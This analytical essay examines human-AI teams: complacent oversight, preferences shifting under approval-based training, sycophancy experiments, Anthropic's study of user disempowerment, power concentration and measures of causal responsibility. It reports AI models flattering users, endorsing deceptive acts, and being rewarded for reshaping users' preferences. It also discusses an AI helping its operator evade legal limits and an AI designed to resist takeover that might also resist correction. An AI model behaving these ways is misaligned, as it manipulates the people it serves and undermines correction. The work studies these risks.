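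Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift to stay in practice, or train on a simulator if that isn't possible. Doctors at the Polish centres did nearly half of their procedures without AI after its introduction (648 of 1,382), and their unaided detection rate still fell. If the tool caused the drop, then regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it. Practice might help more if the doctors received feedback on what they had missed, since Bainbridge argued that working knowledge develops only through use and feedback. None of these studies tested whether it does.

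Training people about AI may help, but the Pakistani trial can't show how much because every participant had the training. After 20 hours of training, wrong advice still lowered scores.

### Ordinary error or misalignment

Suppose a careful doctor approves one wrong dose in a year. This was an error by the test of giving both members the missing fact. Now suppose the share of wrong doses she catches has gradually fallen from 80% to 20% over six months. Each miss is still an error, but the tendency to miss belongs to the team, as it did with the doctor who kept entering doses from memory. The team has become less aligned with its patients' interests, although nobody's goals have changed.

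The other accounts handle this case less well. Nothing is wrong under the intent account, since the assistant is still trying to help. Under the agreement account, the team would count as improved, because the doctor and the assistant now disagree less often. The correction account does capture the fact that she has stopped correcting the assistant, but corrections could also be rare because the assistant makes few mistakes.

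Whether a team's disposition is bad enough to count as misalignment depends on the comparison. If the doctor errs in 10% of orders when she works alone, a team that errs in 4% serves her patients much better than she would alone, but worse than the same pair did at 1%. Alignment in this sense comes in degrees, and it seems most useful to call a team misaligned when its failures follow a stable pattern that someone could predict and correct with reasonable effort. Otherwise every limit of human attention would count as misalignment. If a hospital asks one doctor to watch a nearly faultless system for eight hours, the team will predictably miss the system's faults, even if the hospital tells her to concentrate.

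To find out which situation it is in, the hospital needs to measure the doctor's catch rate, because it can't work that out from the number of patients harmed. It could slip a few known errors into the doctor's queue, block them before they reach the pharmacy, and tell her afterwards. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators stop trusting it, so the planted errors should be rare. Even ten would usually be enough to distinguish a doctor who catches 80% of errors from one who catches 20%.

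## When the human's own goals are the problem

A hospital can test whether a doctor still checks her assistant's work by planting errors in her queue, but this doesn't test whether her goals are good. Her goals can be at fault in three ways. She may want something that harms other people, like the doctor who bills an insurer for a drug the patient never receives. Her requests may conflict with her own considered values. For example, she might tell the assistant in January to demand a written reason for every sleeping-pill prescription, because she thinks she prescribes them too easily, then tell it to stop asking during a hectic week in March. Or her values may change through working with the assistant, as in the slow shift towards advertised drugs.

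These cases need different remedies. With the sleeping pills, the assistant can ask her on a quiet day which instruction she stands by. Asking doesn't help with fraud, because she would stand by it. It helps little with the slow shift, because her answer would come from preferences the assistant has already changed.

### Users who want to harm others

An intent-aligned assistant helps a fraudulent doctor as readily as an honest one, and a more capable assistant helps her more. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad extend this worry to people in general. They argue that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. That may be too pessimistic, since people have also abandoned practices such as legal slavery, often after long arguments about them. But their concern is a good reason not to treat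 what people currently want as the final standard.

Developers usually address this by setting limits that users can't remove. These limits work only if the assistant can detect the harm, which is sometimes difficult because, for example, a false insurance claim can look exactly like a true one.

Assistants also tend to take the user's side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or illegality. The 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, which has the same title, includes 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that all of these posters had, but the models cleared them in 51% of cases. On a separate set of more than 6,000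 statements about doubtful actions, such as deceiving someone, the models endorsed the action in 47% of the replies that clearly took a side.

For the Reddit posts, the models had to give a bare verdict, which isn't how they respond to users. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

### Values that fail in unfamiliar situations

People can also do harm that they never wanted. In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argued that humans probably have safety problems much like those of machine-learning systems. His argument has three premises:

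1. Systems that learn from examples often behave badly in situations unlike those examples.
2. Human values resemble such a system, because they developed in a narrow range of situations.
3. Advanced AI will put people in situations outside that range.

If all three are true, an AI that does exactly what people want could still lead to disaster, because what they want would stop making sense.

Plenty of evidence supports the first premise. An image classifier that is nearly perfect on ordinary photographs can mislabel a photograph after a change too small for a person to see. Researchers call these altered images adversarial examples.

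The second premise is more doubtful, though Dai is right that people give confused answers to moral questions far from their experience. He imagines a computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. Is it acceptable to switch the game off? Does it matter if you save it first but never intend to resume it, or if identical creatures exist in another copy? Most people have no stable intuitions about this, and never switching the game off isn't a safe default either, because it could waste resources that might do more good elsewhere. Addictions and cults show more directly that something can take over a person's motives.

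One objection is that a classifier can be judged wrong against human judgement, but there is no comparable standard for judging human values. Dai's argument needs such a standard, and the natural candidate is what people would accept after careful thought. Another objection is that people can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is unfamiliar. Explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the ones humans evolved in. Dai accepts that instinct and reasoning check each other, but he points out that they can fail together, as when someone reasons towards a conclusion she already wants. These checks might also be good enough against human persuaders but fail against a much stronger one.

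The weak version of this premise, that human judgement fails in some unusual cases, is hard to deny. Dai came to suspect a stronger version, that people behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations and badly outside it. There is little evidence for the stronger version, mainly because no one has experienced most of those situations.

The third premise depends on speed. New technologies would unsettle people's values even without AI, as video games and social media have done to some extent. Dai worries that AI will speed up the invention of such technologies more than it speeds up understanding of how to handle them.

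### Accidental and deliberate corruption

Dai raised two problems that he thought AI safety researchers neglected. In one, an aligned AI unintentionally corrupts human values. It might give people power faster than their moral views can adapt, or offer entertainment that they can't resist. In trying to find out what a person likes most, it would in effect search for adversarial examples in her values. If she sincerely asked for help thinking a question through, it might even produce a persuasive but mistaken moral argument.

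Somebody can also use an AI to change other people's values on purpose. Dai thinks the attacker has an advantage, because success is easy to measure. A drug company can check whether doctors now prescribe its product, and train its system on the result. A doctor who wants an AI to protect her needs it to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a good measure of that. Cutting her off from outside influence would stop the manipulation but also most of her learning.

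This advantage seems real but may be smaller than Dai suggests when facts can settle the matter. An assistant that checks an advertisement against the published trials can protect a doctor from manipulation fairly well without a general theory of it. It would be much less help with a purely moral argument.

Few of Dai's critics rejected the basic concern. Some thought that getting AI to try to help at all was more urgent, and that later AI systems could do most of the work of protecting human values. This plan works only if earlier systems haven't damaged those values too much by then.

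### How approval can change what people approve of

Accidental corruption needs no exotic technology. It could arise from training an assistant on its users' approval:

1. The assistant answers a question.
2. The user approves or disapproves, judging by what she believes and wants at that moment.
3. The developer trains the assistant to give more of the answers that win approval.
4. Those answers gradually change what she believes and wants.
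5. She judges later answers by her new views, so approval now rewards something different.

Nobody has to intend the change. It is enough that some changes in users make them easier to please.

Suppose a doctor rates her assistant from 0 to 10 each week, and she prefers cheap, established drugs. The assistant can *serve* this preference by searching for a suitable cheap drug for each patient. The search sometimes fails, so she gives it 6 a week. Or it can *shift* her preference by promoting advertised drugs, which are always easy to find. She dislikes this at first and gives it 3 a week, but after four weeks she has come to prefer these drugs and gives it 9. (All of these numbers are invented.)

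| Length of time | Total rating for serving | Total rating for shifting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 24 | 12 |
| 8 weeks | 48 | 48 |
| 52 weeks | 312 | 444 |

An assistant that maximises her total rating over more than eight weeks will shift her preference. Her satisfaction over the year is 42% higher than if the assistant had served her original preference, and she reports honestly how she felt in each rating. But judged by her original preference, the year of shifting is worth only 156, half as much as the year of serving.

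### A formal model of changing preferences

In the assistance game, the parameter $\theta$ that encodes what the human cares about never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change from step to step. Their model, a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, consists of possible states of the world $s$, possible states of mind $\theta$, actions $a$ for the AI, a reward function $R_\theta$ for each state of mind, and a rule

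$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t,\, \theta_t,\, a_t)$$

that gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the mind. The AI's action appears in this rule, so it can affect what the person will want.

The model doesn't determine whose evaluation counts when the person at one time disagrees with the same person at another. Maximising her reward as she experiences it means maximising

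the expected value of

$$R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

where $H$ is the number of steps the AI plans for. Each step is scored by her state of mind at that step. Using $\theta_0$ in every term would judge everything by her initial preferences, and using $\theta_H$ in every term would judge everything by her final ones.

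In one of the paper's examples, an AI can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. He rates this at −100 the first time and at +100 each time after that, because it has changed him. Over three steps the total is +100, so an AI that maximises his experienced reward will show him the content, although he objects at the start.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each. The table adds the action each objective would favor in the doctor's case. These entries rest on the assumptions that her preferences would have stayed the same without the promotion, and that she would at first rather have no assistant than one that pushes advertised drugs.

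| Objective | Whose preferences judge the AI | Choice for the doctor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Shift | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Shift | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Serve | Can lock in views she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the AI | Serve | Gives up on helping her improve beyond that |
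| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Serve | May allow almost no action |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Serve | Can still influence her, and plans poorly |
| Privileged reward | One set that someone has chosen as correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every possible version of her must do at least as well as with no AI | Serve, or no help at all | Often only inaction qualifies |

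Judging alignment by the human's initial preferences is also a problem when people would hate getting what they want. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate the life once he has it. An AI faithful to his initial preferences pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

Making the AI plan only a short way ahead would protect the doctor, since shifting takes more than eight weeks to produce a net gain. Carroll and colleagues prove a related general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences and a one-way change between them. If the person's average long-run reward after the change is higher than any the AI could achieve without it, an AI that maximises experienced reward will cause the change once it plans far enough ahead. But short planning has its own dangers. For example, clickbait gets a click today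 but loses trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead has reason to avoid it.

These are toy examples, and the model assumes that the AI knows exactly what people want and how their wants change. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the problem remains even with perfect knowledge. That seems right. The doctor's ratings could fit a different story equally well. Suppose the established drug makes older patients fall, and the assistant keeps showing her the trials that prove it. She is irritated for four weeks, then convinced and grateful. The ratings are identical, but now the shift is an improvement, so no calculation from the ratings alone can distinguish the two cases.

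### What flattery does to people

The feedback loop depends on the AI's answers changing people's views and on people's approval rewarding those answers. Experiments on *sycophancy*, in which an AI excessively agrees with or flatters its user, support both steps. The published article by Cheng and colleagues reports three experiments with 2,405 participants, and the preprint describes two of them in detail.

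In one study, 804 people each read a dispute in which the Reddit community had judged the writer wrong. They imagined being the writer and read an AI's response, which either sided with the writer or agreed with the community. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the AI to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

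| Effect of the flattering AI, compared with the critical one | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief of being in the right (7-point scale) | 2.04 points higher | 1.04 points higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends (7-point scale) | 1.45 points lower | 0.49 points lower |
| Rated quality of the responses | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Stated likelihood of using the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

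The flattering AI mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may explain part of the effect. Participants still called the flattering and critical AIs fair or objective about equally often.

The comparison AI was critical, not neutral, so the gaps combine the effects of flattery and criticism. Nobody had established who was right in the participants' own conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments measured intentions straight after one conversation, not later behaviour. But participants got one AI or the other at random, so the AI's stance clearly changed their views, and they preferred the version that agreed with them.

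### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for such effects in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, they used AI classifiers to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Transcripts seldom show any of this, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

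Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. The main cause was the AI agreeing with what users already believed. It rarely made things up. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

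Signs of actual harm were rarer. Users seemed to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent a partner or relative a message the AI had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

The study found no case in its sample where a user's value judgements had actually become distorted. This is weak evidence that such distortion doesn't happen, because the method could detect it only if the user noticed it and mentioned it in the same conversation. A doctor whose preferences had shifted over a year would do neither. The study also doesn't cover harmful users, because Sharma and colleagues screened out conversations with malicious intent.

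They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Approval was above average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and for those in which users had actually taken on false beliefs. It was well below average where users had acted against their values, probably because the signs of this include regret. This suggests that approval is a reasonable signal of harm only when users notice the harm.

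Evidence that training completes the loop is weaker. Sharma and colleagues took a preference model, an AI that scores answers during training, and had it choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering the user. Its choices were about as disempowering as answers picked without it, so on this test, training would neither drive nor stop the loop. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but this could reflect a change in who gives ratings or how openly people talk to an AI.

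Users may also want to defer, which is often sensible. A patient who follows her doctor's advice loses nothing if the advice serves her own aims.

### Telling learning from corruption

A doctor who changes her mind because of an AI assistant may have learned something or may have been manipulated. Three tests seem natural for telling which happened, but each has counterexamples.

One test is whether the person's earlier self would have endorsed the change. This test correctly counts what happened to Bob as wrong. But if Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, his earlier self would have objected to any evidence that could free him from those beliefs. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot whose user initially approves of his own unhealthy ways of thinking, and by this test the chatbot should encourage them.

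*Does she endorse it on reflection?* The simple version of this test asks the person after the change, when someone who has been thoroughly manipulated will say yes. Most users in Anthropic's study who had adopted false beliefs still held them and expressed no regret. A stronger version asks what she would endorse if she were well informed and free from pressure. Dai has suggested that an AI could use the conclusions of idealised humans in a safe and familiar environment as its ultimate standard, and treat what real people say as evidence about those conclusions. Such an AI could recover if real people's values became corrupted. But it might also overrule people who had learned something the idealised humans never encountered, and somebody has to decide what counts as ideal. An AI that helps her reflect can also steer her, for example with a subtly wrong argument that she can't fault.

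*Did the assistant avoid deceiving the doctor?* Deception is a strong sign of corruption, but its absence is only weak evidence against it. An assistant can show a doctor only true studies and still mislead her by leaving out the ones that favour the cheaper drug. Even if that omission counts as deception, flattery can work on people who know they are dealing with an AI. According to The Decoder, telling participants in the sycophancy research that a response came from an AI did not change its effect.

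The tests work better together because they fail in different cases. It also helps to ask whether the assistant, or whoever built it, gains from the change. An assistant that scores higher once the doctor prefers advertised drugs deserves more suspicion than one that scores the same either way. Such a gain isn't decisive, since a good teacher also gains when students come to love her subject, but a hospital can check for it without first settling what the doctor's true values are. The hospital could also show her the arguments against her new view, from a source the assistant doesn't control, and see whether she still holds it.

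The overall trend may matter more than isolated cases. Sharma and colleagues expect human-AI teams to compete with unaided people well before AI competes with people on its own. If these teams win because they are more efficient, but act on values that AI has distorted, a growing share of important work will reflect values that nobody would have chosen.

### An AI that is faithful to one operator

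Even if nobody's values change, an AI that serves its operator perfectly can be dangerous when the operator is powerful. The argument is that an intent-aligned AI far more capable than any human at science, strategy and persuasion would give its operator unprecedented power. Rulers today need soldiers, officials and engineers who can refuse to cooperate, but an AI faithful to the ruler would not refuse. Operators also change over time, and power may change them, so eventually one will abuse that power.

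The risk that people will abuse AI systems lasts as long as the systems exist, whereas the risk from misalignment could fall sharply once people know how to build aligned ones. A 1% chance of catastrophic abuse each year adds up to about 63% over a century if the annual risk stays constant. If institutions improved enough to halve the annual risk every ten years, the total would never exceed about 18%. Anyone who claims that abuse is almost certain eventually is therefore assuming that institutions won't keep getting better at preventing it, which is hard to know.

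Several operators with similar AI systems might hold each other in check if defence is about as easy as attack. Nobody can use a nuclear weapon unnoticed, which helps deterrence, but an attack planned by AI could be covert and easy to deny. A balance between countries would also do little for people living under a dictator in one of them.

Another reply is that the law could restrict who may use the most powerful systems and for what, as it does with weapons. This is sensible, but an AI faithful only to its operator would help the operator evade those restrictions. Other people would have to enforce them, possibly with weaker AI. Banning such systems would avoid the problem but would require a clear line between permitted and forbidden research, intrusive enforcement, and cooperation from other countries.

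The most radical proposal is to build AI that isn't faithful to any single operator. It would support human rights and democratic institutions across generations and resist anyone who tried to take it over, somewhat like a constitutional court that is meant to resist the government of the day. But an AI that resists takeover may also resist correction. If its designers made a mistake about which rights or institutions to protect, the AI could treat an attempt to fix it as an attack.

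The argument is weak for ordinary users, because a doctor with a faithful assistant still faces colleagues, insurers and courts that have their own assistants. It is much stronger for the few people who might control the most capable systems, including the developers who set the limits for everyone else. As a compromise, an AI could generally accept correction but refuse a short list of requests, such as helping its operator escape legal limits on power. Whoever could change that list would then hold the most important change authority.

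## How much of the outcome was the human's doing

The members of a human-AI team can contribute very unequally to a bad result. A doctor may have typed an overdose herself while her AI assistant did nothing, or she may have clicked "approve" on an overdose the assistant proposed. Her *role responsibility*, the duties for which others hold her to account, is the same in both cases. But her *causal responsibility*, the share of the outcome that her contribution determined, seems smaller if she only approved the dose.

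Researchers have proposed several ways to quantify causal responsibility. None of them determines moral blame or legal liability, and they can produce opposite results for the same event.

### Counting the changes that would make an act decisive

An act is decisive if the outcome would have been different without it. Often nobody's act is decisive, because someone else's would have been enough. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore ask how many other things would have to change before a member's act became decisive. If the smallest such number is $N$, the member's degree of responsibility is

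$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

If the act was not a cause at all, the degree is 0.

Suppose a hospital pays a forged invoice after a clerk and an AI system have both approved it. If the hospital's rules require both approvals, the clerk could have stopped the payment alone. Nothing else has to change, so $N$ is 0 and she scores 1, as does the AI. If one approval is enough, the AI's approval would have released the money even if she had refused. Her approval becomes decisive only if the AI's approval is changed to a refusal. That is one change, so $N$ is 1 and she scores 1/2, as does the AI.

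These scores need not add up to 1, so a score of 1 for the clerk doesn't mean that the AI contributed nothing. The scores total 2 when the hospital needs both approvals and 1 when it needs only one. In an election that a candidate wins 11–0, five voters must switch sides before any of the remaining votes becomes decisive, so each voter scores 1/6 and the total is 11/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning voters scores 1, for a total of 6.

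A low score can be a good sign. If the hospital needs both approvals and both members reject the forged invoice, each scores 1/2 for stopping it, because the other would have stopped it anyway. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to check that a system doesn't depend on a single component.

Timing also affects the scores. Suppose that one approval is enough and the AI approves the invoice before the clerk opens it. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy scores 0, although his throw would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown. Suzy scores 1/2 or 1, depending on whether the model allows a situation in which Billy throws perfectly and still misses. So the clerk's score falls from 1/2 to 0 only because the AI was faster, and the AI's score could double because of the modeler's technical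 choice.

The measure applies when all the facts are known, but people act without knowing all of them. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a person's *degree of blame* as her average degree of responsibility across the situations she considered possible before she acted. If the clerk expected the AI to approve, and thought it equally likely that the hospital needed one approval or both, her degree of blame is 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. In another example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

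The degree of blame depends on whether one uses what a person knew or what she should have known. Suppose a drug kills a patient with high blood pressure, and the doctor had no idea that it was dangerous for such patients. Judged by what she knew, her degree of blame is 0. Judged by what she should have known, it is high if the danger was well documented. "Blame" is a technical term here, and Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, which moral judgements would have to include. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) also reviews a refinement that considers what is normal, since this affects what people call a cause. If the AI approves thousands of invoices a day and the clerk skips her usual check once, many people would probably name the skipped check as the cause.

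### Measuring a typical share

A hospital choosing a level of automation wants to know how much a doctor will contribute on average over thousands of orders, rather than how much she contributed to one past event. Both she and the assistant will make mistakes on some of those orders. Douer and Meyer (2018) developed a measure for this purpose, based on *entropy*, in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*.

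Entropy is the amount of uncertainty about something before you find it out, measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because you can usually guess the result, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. In general,

$$H(X) = -\sum_{x} p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of each possible result $x$.

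Let $X$ be the human's choice and $Y$ the machine's output. Someone who sees only the machine's output can often predict what the human will do. The uncertainty that remains on average, written $H(X\mid Y)$, must come from the human. Douer and Meyer divide it by the total uncertainty about her choice:

$$\text{Resp} = \frac{H(X\mid Y)}{H(X)} = \frac{H(X,Y)-H(Y)}{H(X)}$$

$H(X,Y)$ is the joint uncertainty about the human's choice and the machine's output. Subtracting the uncertainty about the machine's output leaves what the human adds. This version applies when the human's choice determines what the team does.

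Suppose an AI recommends paying half of all invoices, and the clerk departs from its recommendation 10% of the time, whether it recommends payment or rejection. She also approves half of the invoices, so $H(X)$ is 1 bit. Once you know the recommendation, her choice is as uncertain as the flip of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, so her share is 0.47. If she departs from the recommendation only 1% of the time, her share is 0.08. Both shares are larger than the fraction of decisions she changes because rare departures are hard to predict.

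Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simplified model of a weapon system. The machine classifies each object as a target or not, and the operator decides whether to fire. She has her own information, knows how reliable the machine is, and combines the two sources rationally. *Sensitivity* is how well the human or the machine can tell targets from other objects.

| Machine's sensitivity compared with the human's | Human's share |
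|---|---|
| Less than a third | Close to 100% |
| Equal, and both low | 60–80% |
| Equal, and both high | 40–60% |
| More than double | Below 20% |
| More than triple | Close to 0 |

A rational operator mostly follows her own judgment or the machine's, whichever is better, so her share of the outcome shrinks as the machine improves. Her share is larger when she and the machine are both poor detectors than when both are good, because a poor machine gives her little reason to change her mind.

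The table assumes that the operator and the designers care equally about each kind of error. Suppose the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, but its designers worry mainly about missed targets while she worries mainly about killing civilians. They set the machine to label many more objects as targets, so she has to rely more on her own judgement. If the machine's threshold and hers differ more than tenfold, her share rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

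The model gives the operator the same share of the outcome whether she must approve each shot or can only veto it, since she decides on the same information in both cases. The shares are equal only because the model leaves out time, and therefore what happens when she doesn't respond.

Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be misleading. The operator in their model makes the final decision on every shot but may determine very little of the outcome. Applying the rule that responsibility should not exceed authority wouldn't reveal this problem, because she has full authority.

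### A false alarm in a dairy

In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) calculated this share for an operator at a cheese factory in Israel. The factory has 30 milk containers, each with a sensor that alerts the control room when the container is empty. The operator then presses a button that flushes the container with detergent. About once a month one of the sensors short-circuits and reports a full container as empty.

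Each container runs out 4.8 times a day on average and false alerts are far rarer, so an alert is correct 99.975% of the time. The operator can also judge whether a container is empty by remembering when he last filled it, and operators estimate that they are right about 90% of the time. If an alert arrives when he believes the container still has milk, the container is empty 99.8% of the time.

Flushing a container with milk in it costs 5,040 shekels on average. Checking the container first takes 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels in lost production if it is empty. When the operator suspects a false alert, checking has an expected cost of about 748 shekels and flushing about 11, so he should flush every time. If he does, his choice follows the alert exactly and his computed responsibility is zero.

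The paper's expansion of the formula subtracts $H(X)$ where it should subtract $H(Y)$. This doesn't affect the result because the two are equal when the operator always does what the alert indicates.

Douer and colleagues then described three incidents to five employees: a control-room operator, a shift supervisor, a production worker, the quality manager and the chief financial officer. In one, an operator obeyed a false alert during a busy morning and ruined 2,000 litres of milk, at a cost of 10,000 shekels. The control-room operator thought the operator in the story had little responsibility for the loss, but the other four held him fully responsible.

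In another incident, a tired operator obeyed a false alert for a container that someone had filled hours earlier, and the factory lost 2,000 shekels. The supervisor and the two managers now gave him only part of the responsibility, while the production worker still gave him all of it. In the last incident, an operator doubted a correct alert and went to check, which cost 750 shekels. Most of the five thought he had acted properly, but the supervisor, the financial officer and the production worker, who had also blamed operators for trusting the alert, still held him responsible for the delay.

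Five people are too few for general conclusions, and Douer et al. call the answers anecdotal. The colleagues' view of the first incident is more reasonable than the computed zero suggests. The shift supervisor had filled that container half an hour before the alert, and a container normally lasts about four hours, so this alert was much more suspicious than an average one. With the costs above, going to look is worthwhile once the chance that milk remains exceeds about 13%. The operator may not have known when the container was filled, but he could have asked the supervisor, as three of the colleagues pointed out. The calculation left out this easier option.

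By Chockler and Halpern's measure, the operator in the first incident scores 1, because the milk would have survived if he hadn't pressed the button. The sensor fault also scores 1. On the entropy measure, the operator scores 0 because he followed the best general policy. These results are compatible because Chockler and Halpern's measure concerns what ruined this milk, while the entropy measure concerns what a rational operator contributes on average over many alerts. The colleagues were judging a particular loss, so an average share of zero can't show they were wrong.

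*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) later proposed three measures for past events, two of which apply to a single interaction.

### What the entropy measure misses

The score measures how unpredictable an operator's choices are to someone who sees the machine's output, which often differs from how much the operator influences the result. An operator who ignores the alerts and flips a coin gets the maximum score of 1, because nobody can predict his choices from the alerts. An operator who always does the opposite of what the alert indicates scores 0, although he reverses every decision.

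It also doesn't measure whether the human's corrections are good or bad. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 recommendations, 500 yes and 500 no, and ten are wrong. If one doctor reverses exactly those ten, the team makes no errors. If another reverses ten correct recommendations instead, the team makes 20. Both doctors score 0.08 if each reverses five yeses and five noes.

Agreement causes a similar problem. A doctor who examines every patient and independently agrees with a flawless assistant scores 0, the same as a doctor who approves everything without looking, but the two would behave very differently if the assistant broke down. A hospital could tell them apart by having doctors record their own answers before seeing the assistant's, at least for a sample of cases.

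A high share would be a bad goal, because a hospital could raise its doctors' share by buying a worse AI assistant, and Douer and Meyer don't present it as one. The measure is more useful as a warning. If the hospital describes a doctor as the safeguard against the assistant's errors but her share is close to zero, either the assistant makes almost no errors or she isn't catching them.

Designers don't appear in the formula. At the dairy, somebody chose a sensor that reports a full container as empty when it fails, and somebody decided that one button press was enough to flush 2,000 litres of milk. The formula takes these decisions as given. Douer and Meyer accept that developers may share responsibility, but their model gives designers no share of their own, even though designers' preferences affect the human's share. Chockler and Halpern's measure can include designers. If a second sensor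 would have prevented the loss, the decision to do without one scores 1. The drawback is that many other people may also score 1, including whoever approved the budget.

Finally, the entropy measure assumes that the odds stay the same over time. If a doctor gradually stops checking her assistant's orders, the odds change, and a six-month average would not describe how she worked at the start or at the end. Douer and Meyer recommend recalculating the share at intervals to see whether it stabilizes.

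### Comparing the team with the human alone

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) proposes a method that includes designers and accounts for what each party should have known. It applies to a common arrangement in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a human. For each wrong decision, the method tests whether the human would have made the same mistake working alone.

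Qi and colleagues tried this on diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays. A simple image classifier stood in for the AI, and a stronger one stood in for the doctor. The table gives the number of errors of each kind.

| Would the human alone have been wrong? | Did the AI flag the case? | Who is responsible | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The human | 2 |
| Yes | No | The AI and whoever designed the flagging | 83 |
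| No | Either | The AI and whoever designed the flagging | 73 |

Only 2 of the 158 errors are attributable to the human. No doctor took part, so these numbers aren't evidence about real clinics, but they show how a badly designed flagging system can let errors through without the human seeing them.

It is harder to argue that the AI and the designer caused the 83 errors in the middle row. The human would have been wrong too, so flagging these cases would not have prevented the errors. Qi and colleagues hold the AI and the designer responsible anyway, arguing that a responsible AI should always consider whether asking a human might help. That duty is reasonable, but failing in it is different from causing an error. The missing flag would score 0 on Chockler and Halpern's measure.

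The method is also too lenient towards a human who follows bad advice. Suppose the AI flags a case and the doctor adopts its tentative answer, which is wrong, when she would have been right on her own. The mistake would not have happened without the AI, so the method holds only the AI and the designer responsible, even if the correct answer was plain in the image.

Qi and colleagues also define an overall score for the decision to introduce an AI. Before any discount for the money or time it saves, this is

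$$\delta = \max\{0,\; P(\text{error}\mid\text{team}) - P(\text{error}\mid\text{human alone})\}$$

If a doctor makes errors in 10% of cases when working alone and in 4% with an assistant, the score is 0. This seems right as a judgement on the hospital's decision, but the assistant may still have caused some of the remaining errors, in patients whom the doctor would have treated correctly alone.

The blameworthiness score depends on what the team's result is compared with. In a second test, GPT-4 replaced one of two human graders of school essays. The mixed pair scored 0.478 for agreement with the correct grades, where 1 is perfect, and Qi and colleagues report a blameworthiness of 0.522, which is 1 minus that score. This assumes the alternative was perfect grading. A fair comparison would use the score of two human graders, because they also disagree with each other.

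Another approach uses the *Shapley value*, a measure from cooperative game theory that averages what each member adds over every order in which the members could join. Its shares do add up to the whole. For the forged invoice, the clerk and the AI each get 1/2 whether the hospital needed one approval or both, so the Shapley value does not capture the distinction that Chockler and Halpern's measure does. Qi and colleagues object that it can assign more blame to members simply because they do more of the work.

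### How people divide responsibility

People may judge their own contribution fairly well without calculating entropies. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had 60 students act as factory inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be longer. A red or green light showed how an automated system had classified the item. They varied how well the students and the system could tell good items from bad, and compared the students' actual contribution with that of a perfectly rational inspector.

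| Student's ability | System's ability | Rational share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

The largest gap was among low-ability students who had a good system. Because they relied on their own judgement far more than they should have, they had a larger share in the outcome but distinguished good items from bad less well than the system would have alone.

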